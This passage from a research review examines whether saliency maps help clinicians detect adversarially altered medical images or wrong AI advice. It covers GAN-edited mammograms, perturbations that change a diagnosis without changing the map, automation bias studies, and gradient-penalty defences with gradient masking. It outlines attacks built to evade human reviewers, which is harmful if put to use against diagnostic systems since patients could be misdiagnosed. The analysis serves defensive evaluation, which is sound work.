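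When participants listed what the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features they named with saliency maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may distract people from properties of the whole image, such as contrast. Maps might therefore also distract people from a faint perturbation of every pixel.

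Müller's review suggests that the benefit of a map depends on the task. Maps usually helped people judge the model only when its prediction was wrong, which fits Folke and colleagues' results. They usually helped people classify the image themselves only when the prediction was right. Someone guarding against attacks may have to do both tasks, and a map that helps them doubt the model could also make its wrong label more convincing.

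A bad explanation map can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 participants in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. An attacker who can manipulate the map might therefore do more harm than one who leaves it unreadable, though the experiment didn't involve attacks.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

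Medical experts might find altered images more easily because they know what a real scan should look like. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested five breast-imaging specialists whose experience ranged from less than one year to 14 years. They labelled each mammogram real, not real or unsure, without seeing saliency maps or AI diagnoses.

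Zhou and colleagues made the altered mammograms with a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. The system inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and removed it from mammograms of patients with cancer. These edits change the visible content, unlike the faint perturbations in most detector benchmarks. Of the 363 mammograms that a diagnostic model had classified correctly, it misclassified the altered versions of 251 (69.1%).

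The specialists first judged 436 mammograms, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples of an original next to its altered version and an image of the difference, and judged 440 new mammograms. The table shows how many of each kind they identified correctly before and after this training:

| Experience | Altered, before | Altered, after | Real, before | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
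| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The table doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside. The reader with 13 years of experience caught more altered images mainly by calling more images fake, including half of the real ones. Overall accuracy rose only for the reader with 12 years of experience, from 67% to 75%. It stayed at 82% for the best reader and fell for the other three.

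False alarms were common. In an earlier session, the readers judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all of them were real, and three readers called between 40% and 45% of them fake. Such rates would be unworkable in a clinic where nearly every scan is genuine.

The study gives a baseline for how well experts detect altered images without maps, but maps might not improve on it for this kind of attack. If the model reports cancer because it detected an inserted lesion, the map should highlight that lesion just as it would a real one. Explanations seem more promising for faint perturbations, where the model's diagnosis conflicts with the visible anatomy.

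Zhou and colleagues argue that radiologists could easily catch even faint perturbations, because the model's wrong diagnosis wouldn't match what they see. This protection depends on radiologists reaching their own diagnosis. Studies of wrong AI advice show how far they do so when software has already offered one.

### When the prediction changes and the map does not

A saliency map can help a radiologist notice a faint perturbation only if the map changes when the prediction does. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, using 191,229 chest X-rays, 7,022 brain scans and seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

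Their measure, prediction–saliency correlation or PSC, compares each original image with a perturbed version. Let $a_i$ be the change in the prediction for pair $i$ and $b_i$ the change in the map. As Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, both changes are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 for identical distributions and grow as the distributions overlap less. PSC is the ordinary correlation between the two:

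$$\mathrm{PSC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Suppose the predictions for three pairs change by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the maps change by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, PSC is 1. If the maps instead change by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, PSC is −0.5.

Zhang and colleagues used PSC to test sensitivity and robustness. For sensitivity, they made perturbations that change the prediction and checked whether the map changed too. If sensitivity is low, a person watching the map would miss attacks. For robustness, they made perturbations that change the map and checked whether the prediction changed too. If robustness is low, that person could be alarmed by a change in the map when the prediction hasn't changed.

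On the chest X-rays, the best PSC was 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0 to 0.25). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so even at 0.25, changes in the predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in the changes to the maps.

PSC has two weaknesses as a guide to what people would notice. It ignores the size of the changes, so map changes of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 would also give a PSC of 1 in the example, even though nobody could see them. It can also be low because every attack changes the prediction by nearly the same amount, which leaves little variation for changes in the map to correlate with. A low PSC is therefore easier to interpret alongside direct evidence that the map stayed the same.

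Zhang and colleagues provide such evidence from a commercial prototype whose internals they couldn't inspect. They perturbed the X-rays in a way that lowered the prototype's AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients with and without a disease, by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map. A radiologist relying on the map would have had no warning. The gradient map of the linear model described earlier would give no warning either, because it never changes.

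Two radiologists also tried to identify the perturbed images among 270 pairs of chest X-rays, and were right less than 44.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues mention X-rays but not maps in their summary of this test, so it is best treated as a test of the images alone. If the task was to pick the altered image from each pair, guessing would give about 135 correct answers. A score of 44.8% is 121, which is low but could plausibly be due to chance. The radiologists apparently could not detect these perturbations by eye, and the low sensitivity scores suggest that the maps would have helped little.

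### Surgeons' judgements of fracture maps

Maps might be more informative if the model were harder to fool. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) took five image classifiers that other researchers had made robust on ImageNet, plus one standard classifier. They retrained only the last layer of each to recognise bone fractures, then attacked all six with PGD on a test set of 506 X-rays, changing each pixel by at most 4/255.

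Two orthopaedic surgeons marked the areas they considered critical for diagnosis on 69 X-rays of fractures. Najafi and colleagues then calculated how many of the marked points fell within the top 15% of each map. A map that highlighted pixels at random would cover about 15% of them:

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD | Points covered, gradient map | Points covered, integrated gradients |
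|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 63% | 57% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 59% | 53% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 48% | 46% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 61% | 52% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 40% | 25% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0% | 26% | 11% |

The standard model was right on 93.5% of unaltered X-rays, but its integrated-gradients maps covered fewer of the surgeons' points than random maps would. The robust models did much better, though their ranking under attack doesn't fully match their ranking on maps, since Revisiting is fourth under attack but second on gradient maps. The comparison can't show that robustness itself caused the improvement, because it covers only six models and they also differ in design.

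The surgeons also looked at three kinds of map for ten of the X-rays and confirmed that the more robust models focused more on the fractures. Najafi and colleagues don't report a score for these judgements or say whether the surgeons knew which model had produced each map. A larger group of six radiologists gave similar opinions in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They rated maps from 0 to 5 and scored those from an adversarially trained model significantly higher.

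Expert approval doesn't establish that a map describes the model correctly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the model's parameters, so their maps could look sensible whatever the model had learned. Najafi and colleagues' coverage measure has the same limitation because it compares the map with the surgeons' marks, not with what drives the prediction.

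The surgeons never had to find altered X-rays, and more plausible maps could make such X-rays harder to find. Najafi and colleagues observed that during an attack, the robust models often kept their focus on the anatomy, while the standard model's focus shifted or became erratic. A surgeon might be alerted by an erratic map but would see no sign of tampering in one that stays on the fracture. The attack still lowered the robust models' accuracy by 12 to 29 points, and Najafi and colleagues don't report how the maps looked for the images it caused those models to misclassify.

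*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) describes a prototype tool that shows users an image with its Grad-CAM map and asks them to help identify altered images. A detector then learns from their answers. The paper leaves open whether people would detect altered images better than software does, and whether more robust explanations would help them. To answer the second question, researchers would need to compare people who see the maps with people who see only the images, and to include attacks that leave the map unchanged.

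## Experiments in which experts receive AI advice that is sometimes wrong

A doctor who can't see that someone has altered a scan may still notice that the software's diagnosis doesn't fit the image. How often doctors notice depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly wrong advice can sway radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion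 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Wrong advice can also change how closely readers look at images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They looked at those cases less often and for less time. False alarms affected eye movements much less. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), fixations on cases that the AI had wrongly flagged lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without AI.

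A saliency map might counteract this by getting the reader to look at the image again. But if the model missed a tumour, its map probably won't highlight it either.

### How experts check an explanation

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units in 2024. The researchers showed them a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will trigger an alarm. For two patients, the tool listed the three measurements that each of two explanation methods ranked as contributing most to the prediction. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was first on one method's list and missing from the other's.

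The disagreement didn't bother the participants much. Twelve of the 14 said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would investigate an alert "even if the explanation's not that great". Three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

The clinicians mainly checked whether the explanation fitted their own understanding of the case. Twelve said that agreement with their own view increased their trust. This check can expose an absurd explanation, but when the clinician and the model make the same mistake, the explanation confirms the error. Four participants said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

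Every prediction in the interviews was correct, so they can't show whether good explanations would lead clinicians to accept bad alerts. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether imperfect explanations would lead clinicians to dismiss good alerts. Participants also expected to need explanations less as they became familiar with a tool. If they are right, experienced users might no longer be checking explanations when something goes wrong.

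For images, checking an explanation mostly means checking which regions it highlights. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists compared 912 scans with their Grad-CAM maps. They judged whether the highlighted regions were clinically significant parts of a tumour, whether the map missed anything worrying, and whether it highlighted irrelevant features. Irrelevant highlights could be a sign that a model relies on an artefact of the scan.

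The maps in that study matched the radiologists' own markings fairly well. The usual measure of overlap between a highlighted region $M$ and a marked region $R$ is the area they share divided by the area that either covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

The average overlap in the study was 0.72, which is what two 100-pixel regions would have if they shared 84 of the 116 pixels they cover together. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% without the maps to 99.9% with them. However, they always saw the maps on their second reading of the same scans, so some of the gain may have come from reading the scans twice.

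In a chest X-ray benchmark led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, researchers tested seven saliency methods on ten common conditions. All seven were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the conditions, Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. Rajpurkar concluded that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Some clinics already use saliency maps for quality assurance.

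A saliency map may highlight the wrong part of an image because the model relied on that part, or because the model relied on the right part and the saliency method failed to show it. Only the first is a reason to distrust the prediction, but the radiologist can't tell from the map which one happened.

Experts can interpret the same map differently, even when it highlights the right area. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, a study of lung-cancer screening, radiologists named the main feature, such as a vessel or a nodule, in each of 41 highlighted areas. Only five areas received the same answer from every radiologist who labelled them. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, professionals trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heat map 45.8% of the time and agreed with it completely 22.2% of the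 time. If experts disagree with maps this often in ordinary use, an odd map is a weak sign that something is wrong with a particular image.

### Altered advice on mammograms

The most encouraging result for heat maps comes from a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations in three rounds at least a month apart, first unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with both recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

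In half of the altered readings, the radiologist saw the advice before making a decision. Following the wrong advice there counted as automation bias. In the other half, the radiologist made a decision first and then saw the advice, and the researchers counted how often a correct first decision changed to match the wrong advice. The table shows the results:

| When the radiologist saw the wrong advice | Followed it, no map | Followed it, with map |
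|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After deciding | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The maps appear to have halved both errors, but every radiologist saw them in the last round. By then, the radiologists had read each examination twice and received one round of advice with nearly a third of the recommendations altered. They may have remembered some cases or become more sceptical of the AI. A comparison group that read the examinations a third time without maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from the maps.

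The study's own statistical model also suggests a smaller effect than the raw counts do. An odds ratio compares the odds of an error under two conditions, and for automation bias the counts give

$$\frac{32/148}{65/115} \approx 0.38.$$

The adjusted model gave an odds ratio of 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71. That ratio would reduce an error rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't say what the model adjusted for.

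The researchers altered the recommendation after the AI had produced it. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't say whether they also altered the map, which is a bigger uncertainty. If they didn't, radiologists saw a wrong category alongside a map made for the original recommendation, which was probably closer to the truth. The map would then have been a clue to the AI's real answer. When the model itself makes a mistake, or an attacker has fooled it, the map comes from the same faulty computation as the prediction and offers no such clue.

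Experience reduced automation bias only somewhat. Without maps, the rate was 41.7% for the two least experienced radiologists and 30.0% for the two most experienced. With maps, it fell to 20.0% for the least experienced, while about one in six altered cases still misled the most experienced. With two people in each group, these differences could easily reflect individual habits. The AI's 30% error rate was also much higher than a clinic would tolerate, and half of the examinations showed cancer, so the percentages don't estimate how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice.

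In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an article for trainees, Pesapane warns that a saliency map shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Pesapane's first recommendation is that radiologists form their own opinion before they open the AI's output. The study gives little support for this. Radiologists who had already decided still switched to the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, and those who saw the advice first followed it in 36.1%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the second may include cases that the radiologist would have misjudged unaided.

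A different mammography experiment found no such benefit from explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, although radiologists often opened the heat map, often before looking at the AI's suggestion, their errors didn't differ significantly between the experimental groups. Overall, they were right 78% of the time when they consulted a correct suggestion and wrong 72% of the time when they consulted an incorrect one. This was a pilot study, so it could have missed a modest effect.

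### What 51 studies measured

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Most were small, with a median of ten participants, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly:

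| Outcome | Studies | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for some explanation | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians usually like explanations and say they help. Far fewer studies checked what happens when the model is wrong, and their results are evenly split. More trust is a benefit only if the model is reliable, so the gains in trust in the table's second row can't offset the results in the last row.

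The count for diagnostic decisions is also too favourable, because some studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI at all. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Ud Din and colleagues count this as an improvement, although almost all of it came from the prediction, and the further gain with the maps wasn't statistically significant.

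The maps did change some diagnoses, and 31% of those changes were wrong. The 35 surgeons made 875 diagnoses in each round, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points is about seven diagnoses. If every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one, the net gain was 69% minus 31%, or 38% of the changes. Seven is 38% of about 18, so the maps would have changed only about 18 diagnoses, correcting roughly 12 or 13 and spoiling five or six.

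More detailed explanations can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on breast cancer, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed AI output, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location and then better maps with confidence values. They diagnosed less accurately with the detailed versions than with the simplest one. They also understood the detailed output less well, and their trust didn't change.

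In another experiment, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, whichever explanation they saw. Ud Din and colleagues treat this as evidence that explanations such as SHAP don't prevent automation bias. However, they describe the 86% once as agreement on deliberately misclassified cases and once as agreement with the AI's predictions in general. The second reading would be much less alarming, since following a mostly correct model is reasonable. Under either reading, the result doesn't show that explanations caused the agreement, which would require a comparison with advice given without explanations.

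In the largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found on this question, 92 radiologists made a total of 2,760 decisions with AI suggestions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes made them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. Different radiologists saw different versions, so the effect of the maps could be separated from the effect of a later reading, which wasn't possible in Pesapane's study. The reviewers left the experiment out of their main analysis because its explanations were designed by hand. Although this makes it a poor test of any particular saliency method, it is still a reasonable test of how radiologists use heat maps.

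Results may differ again in a working hospital. When 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, they didn't change their diagnoses. Physicians who disregard AI advice can't be misled by its errors or helped by its explanations.

The two positive results for safety came from designs that made clinicians compare cases or arguments. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which helped them match their trust to the AI's reliability. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparison makes people think more actively than a highlighted region, which they can look at passively. That is plausible, but the samples were small and no large trial compared either design directly with saliency maps.

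### Good and bad explanations of right and wrong advice

Most of these experiments compare having an explanation with not having one. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) also varied the explanation's quality. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right in 70% of cases.

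Three experienced radiologists had rated the clinical correctness of every explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. Clinical correctness differs from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. A clinically correct explanation can accompany wrong advice, for example if a map highlights a real abnormality that the model has misnamed.

Across all X-rays, the four conditions didn't differ significantly, but differences appeared once Kayser and colleagues separated right from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Wrong advice was most persuasive when its written explanation was relatively correct. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

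Maps helped when their quality matched that of the advice and harmed when it didn't. In one example, the AI wrongly reported atelectasis, a collapsed part of the lung, and poor explanations helped participants spot the mistake. In another, it wrongly reported bleeding in the lung, and good explanations led participants to accept the false finding. Poor explanations could also make people reject correct advice. When the quality of the map and the advice didn't match, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a map than with no explanation.

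An attacker would want a wrong prediction with a sensible-looking map, the same mismatch that caused the harm here. Security tests of explanation methods showed that attackers with full access to a model can often produce one. Natural errors are more likely to come with poor explanations, since Kayser and colleagues found that explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of correct advice. The benefit of maps against ordinary mistakes may therefore disappear against an attacker who plans for the map.

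Participants' preferences poorly matched what helped them. They ranked written explanations highest and maps lowest, slightly below no explanation. They estimated that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, though both gave equally accurate advice. Their low trust in the maps may have kept them from following some of the wrong advice.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's advice stays the same but its explanation becomes nonsense (*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*). Their AI recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and explains each dose by listing how much each factor contributed. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first by themselves, then with the AI's dose, and then with both the dose and its explanation. Their average distance from an expert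 panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the improvement from adding the explanation wasn't statistically significant.

For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the factors without warning the clinicians, and had experts check that the results were medically implausible. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. This shows that the clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations, since the shuffling would otherwise have done no harm.

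This result doesn't show that the nonsense explanations led doctors to choose worse doses, because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. A doctor who saw an absurd explanation and became less confident would score lower, even though a safety check should reduce confidence in a system that gives absurd reasons. Separate figures for dose errors and confidence would show whether the doses got worse or the doctors only became less confident.

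The genuine explanations have a different problem, which concerns anyone who checks explanations against medical knowledge. The system starts with a variant of SHAP that also scores pairs of factors. It then chooses the contributions $\alpha$ to minimise

$$\text{misfit to the model}(\alpha) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, C_k(\alpha),$$

where each $C_k$ is a penalty for contradicting a medical rule and $\lambda_k$ sets its strength. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 and the blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The unconstrained explanation said that this combination had lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the penalty, the explanation said that it had raised the dose.

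The penalty changed only the explanation, not the model that recommends the dose. If the original explanation was a statistical error, the penalty may have fixed it. But if the model did respond to rising blood sugar in the wrong direction, the penalty hid a dangerous fault from the doctors who were supposed to find it. Experts judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. As with the surgeons' approval of fracture maps, the experts' ratings don't show that the explanations describe the model correctly.

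### Why spotting a wrong prediction is not judging its stability

An expert needs to know what the scan shows to notice wrong advice, but judging a prediction's stability requires knowing how the model would respond to slightly different versions of the scan, which medical training doesn't teach. A radiologist can be certain that the model is right to report a tumour even when changing each pixel's brightness by one step would flip the prediction.

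In Pesapane's study, the researchers deliberately chose the wrong categories, so a radiologist who rejected one had caught an error that the model never made. The model's own prediction for that mammogram could have been correct and either very stable or fragile, and the radiologist's decision would not show which.

A saliency map helps little in judging how stable a prediction is, because it usually leaves out the score gap and gradient size that determine how much the input must change to flip the prediction. Medical knowledge might help with larger, meaningful changes, such as a different patient position. But an expert who expects the diagnosis to stay the same after such a change is predicting what a good model would do, and this model may behave differently.

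Very few studies seem to have directly tested whether clinicians can tell that a prediction would survive a small change to the image. None of the six outcomes in the review by Ud Din and colleagues measures this. In the intensive-care interviews, six participants came closest to asking for this information when they said they wanted to see how certain the tool was and whether it might be biased. A confidence score would partly meet that request, but a model can be very confident in a prediction that a tiny perturbation would flip.

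Researchers could test experts by showing them two scans with the model's predictions and asking which prediction would flip with a smaller change to its scan. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest change that flips a prediction, and a proof of stability gives a lower limit. Researchers could use pairs in which one scan's upper limit is below the other's lower limit, so that the right answer is known. Guessing would score 50%. Experts who see explanation maps would have to do better than experts who see only the scans and the model's confidence to show that the maps help.

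## Training experiments that penalise the wrong explanations

Retraining a model with a penalty on attributions to irrelevant features should stop those features from influencing its predictions, so it seems the model will be harder to fool.

That conclusion rests on confusing misleading cues with adversarial perturbations. A misleading cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a stamp that one hospital puts on the X-rays of its sickest patients. A model that relies on the stamp will fail at hospitals that don't use it, even if no one attacks the model. An adversarial perturbation can use any feature, including those that are relevant to the right answer.

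Suppose two features are both 1 in every positive training example and both −1 in every negative one, but only $x_1$ has a real connection to the class. A model with the score $x_1 + x_2$ relies partly on $x_2$. A penalty on $x_2$ could turn the score into $2x_1$, which fits the training data equally well and will do better on new data because it ignores $x_2$. However, the new model is no harder to attack. At the input (1, 1), both models have a score of 2 and an L∞ flip distance of 1. The L2 flip distance falls from 1.41 to 1, because an attacker can now put the whole change into one feature with twice the weight.

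### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes the best-known penalty for misleading cues, called "right for the right reasons". An expert first fills in a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_n \log p_{n,y_n} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

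where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for example $n$, $y_n$ is the correct class and the $\theta_i$ are the model's weights.

- The "right answers" term is the ordinary training error, which is small when the correct classes get high probabilities.
- The "right reasons" term takes the input gradient of the log probabilities, keeps only the entries that the expert marked, and adds up their squares.
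- The last term keeps the weights small, a common precaution against overfitting.

The loss shrinks gradients on irrelevant features but does not constrain those on relevant features. Ross chose this because a model can correctly have small gradients far from a class boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be.

The setting $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Developers normally tune such settings on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same misleading cue, so the model may score best on them with no penalty. Ross recommends increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

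The main image test was Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of training images but only 55% of test images. The same design was right on 96% of test images when trained and tested on normal digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to the normal level.

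Another test mixed flower measurements into a table of breast-tumour data. Removing the flower measurements from the test set lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with the penalty had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

The expert may not have to mark every example. In a set of tiny coloured images, either of two rules was enough to identify the class, and a network trained in the ordinary way consistently learned the same one. Marking the pixels used by that rule made the network learn the other. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training batch included them. Ross also tried doing without an expert, by marking the features with the largest gradients as off limits and training again. One round of this was enough on Decoy MNIST, although someone still has to judge which of the resulting models relies on the right features.

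In the decoy and tumour tests, the researchers planted the cue themselves, so they knew where it was. Real cues can be harder to mark, especially if they are spread over the whole image, like a scanner's contrast.

### Newer tests on misleading cues

The original loss constrains the gradient only at the training examples. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the penalty to a ball around each example, so a model can't avoid it at one point while relying on the cue nearby. This raised accuracy by an average of 6 points over the best earlier methods, and marking 20% of the training examples was enough.

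A re-test from November 2026, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, is less favourable to penalties in general. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel planted cues in a purpose-built dataset and compared penalties on attributions with data augmentation, which uses the expert's marks to create altered training images. Penalties raised the share of importance on the relevant evidence by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Augmentation raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with the clearest gains where the cue could be separated from the object. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they used different data and comparisons, but the re-test shows that explanations can improve far more than the model's behaviour.

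Experts can also mark which parts of an image are relevant. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) describes CYBORG, a loss that penalises a network for using regions that people did not consider important. It improved accuracy on synthetic faces, fake irises and chest X-rays. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) extends the approach to the saliency maps for both the right and the wrong class. This improved generalisation overall, but on faces from one image generator, one version of the method had an AUC of 0.35 and the baseline 0.38, both worse than guessing. These tests measure generalisation to new kinds of image, not resistance to adversarial perturbations.

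### Why small gradients should limit small attacks

If the mask marks every feature, the penalty makes the model less sensitive to all of them, and no expert is needed to decide which ones matter. This version usually penalises the gradient of the training error and is based on double backpropagation, a method from the early 1990s.

The reason to expect protection is a first-order approximation, which treats the error $\ell$ as a straight line near the input. If a perturbation $v$ changes no number by more than ε, then

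$$\ell(x+v) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \;\le\; \ell(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \Bigl|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\Bigr|.$$

FGSM reaches this upper limit. If the sum of absolute gradients is small, even the worst small perturbation can't raise the error much, as long as the approximation holds.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turn this into a bound on the flip distance. They define $\ell$ as the best rival's score minus the correct class's score, so it is negative as long as the prediction is right. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the most by which the straight line can underestimate $\ell$ for changes up to ε. The prediction can't flip within ε if

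$$\frac{-\ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\sum_i |\partial \ell/\partial x_i|} \ge \epsilon.$$

For the earlier linear model with weights (3, −1, 2), $\omega$ is zero and the left side equals the exact flip distance, 0.25. Halving the weights and the bias halves every gradient but also halves the score, so the flip distance is still 0.25. A defence therefore needs small gradients, a large lead for the correct class and a small $\omega$, but the penalty directly controls only the gradients.

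### Gradient masking

A network with a large $\omega$ can be flat at the input but steep a tiny step away. An attack that follows the gradient then gets no useful direction and fails, even though a small perturbation would succeed. This is called gradient masking, and it means the defence makes adversarial examples harder to compute without making them rarer.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that defensive distillation can make a network's gradients zero. This defence trains a network on the probabilities output by an earlier network and divides all scores by a constant, 50 in their tests, during training but not afterwards. A lead of 5 points in training therefore becomes 250 in use. The gradient of the error is then roughly proportional to $e^{-250}$, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which ordinary software rounds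 to zero.

FGSM therefore left most of the MNIST digits unchanged, and the distilled network looked secure. But multiplying every score by 50 doesn't move the boundary between classes, so the change needed to flip a prediction is the same size as before. Adversarial examples made on other networks fooled the distilled network at least as easily as they fooled an undefended one.

This suggests three checks. Attacks that don't use gradients should do no better than those that do. Examples transferred from another model should fool the defended model less often than examples made for it directly. As in tests of detectors, very large changes to the input should always fool the model.

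### Robustness tests of gradient penalties

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on small networks that recognised handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. The penalised networks were the most accurate against FGSM examples made on other networks when the perturbations were large. Adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better at perturbation sizes up to 0.3, the size used in their training.

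The penalty gave less protection when the attacker used the penalised network's own gradients. The network was still more accurate than an undefended one, but its accuracy fell faster than that of the adversarially trained network. Ross and Doshi-Velez's conclusion that the penalty protects "as much or more than adversarial training" therefore doesn't hold for an attacker with access to the model. They had also chosen the penalty's strength by the network's accuracy on transferred examples, which favours the transfer results.

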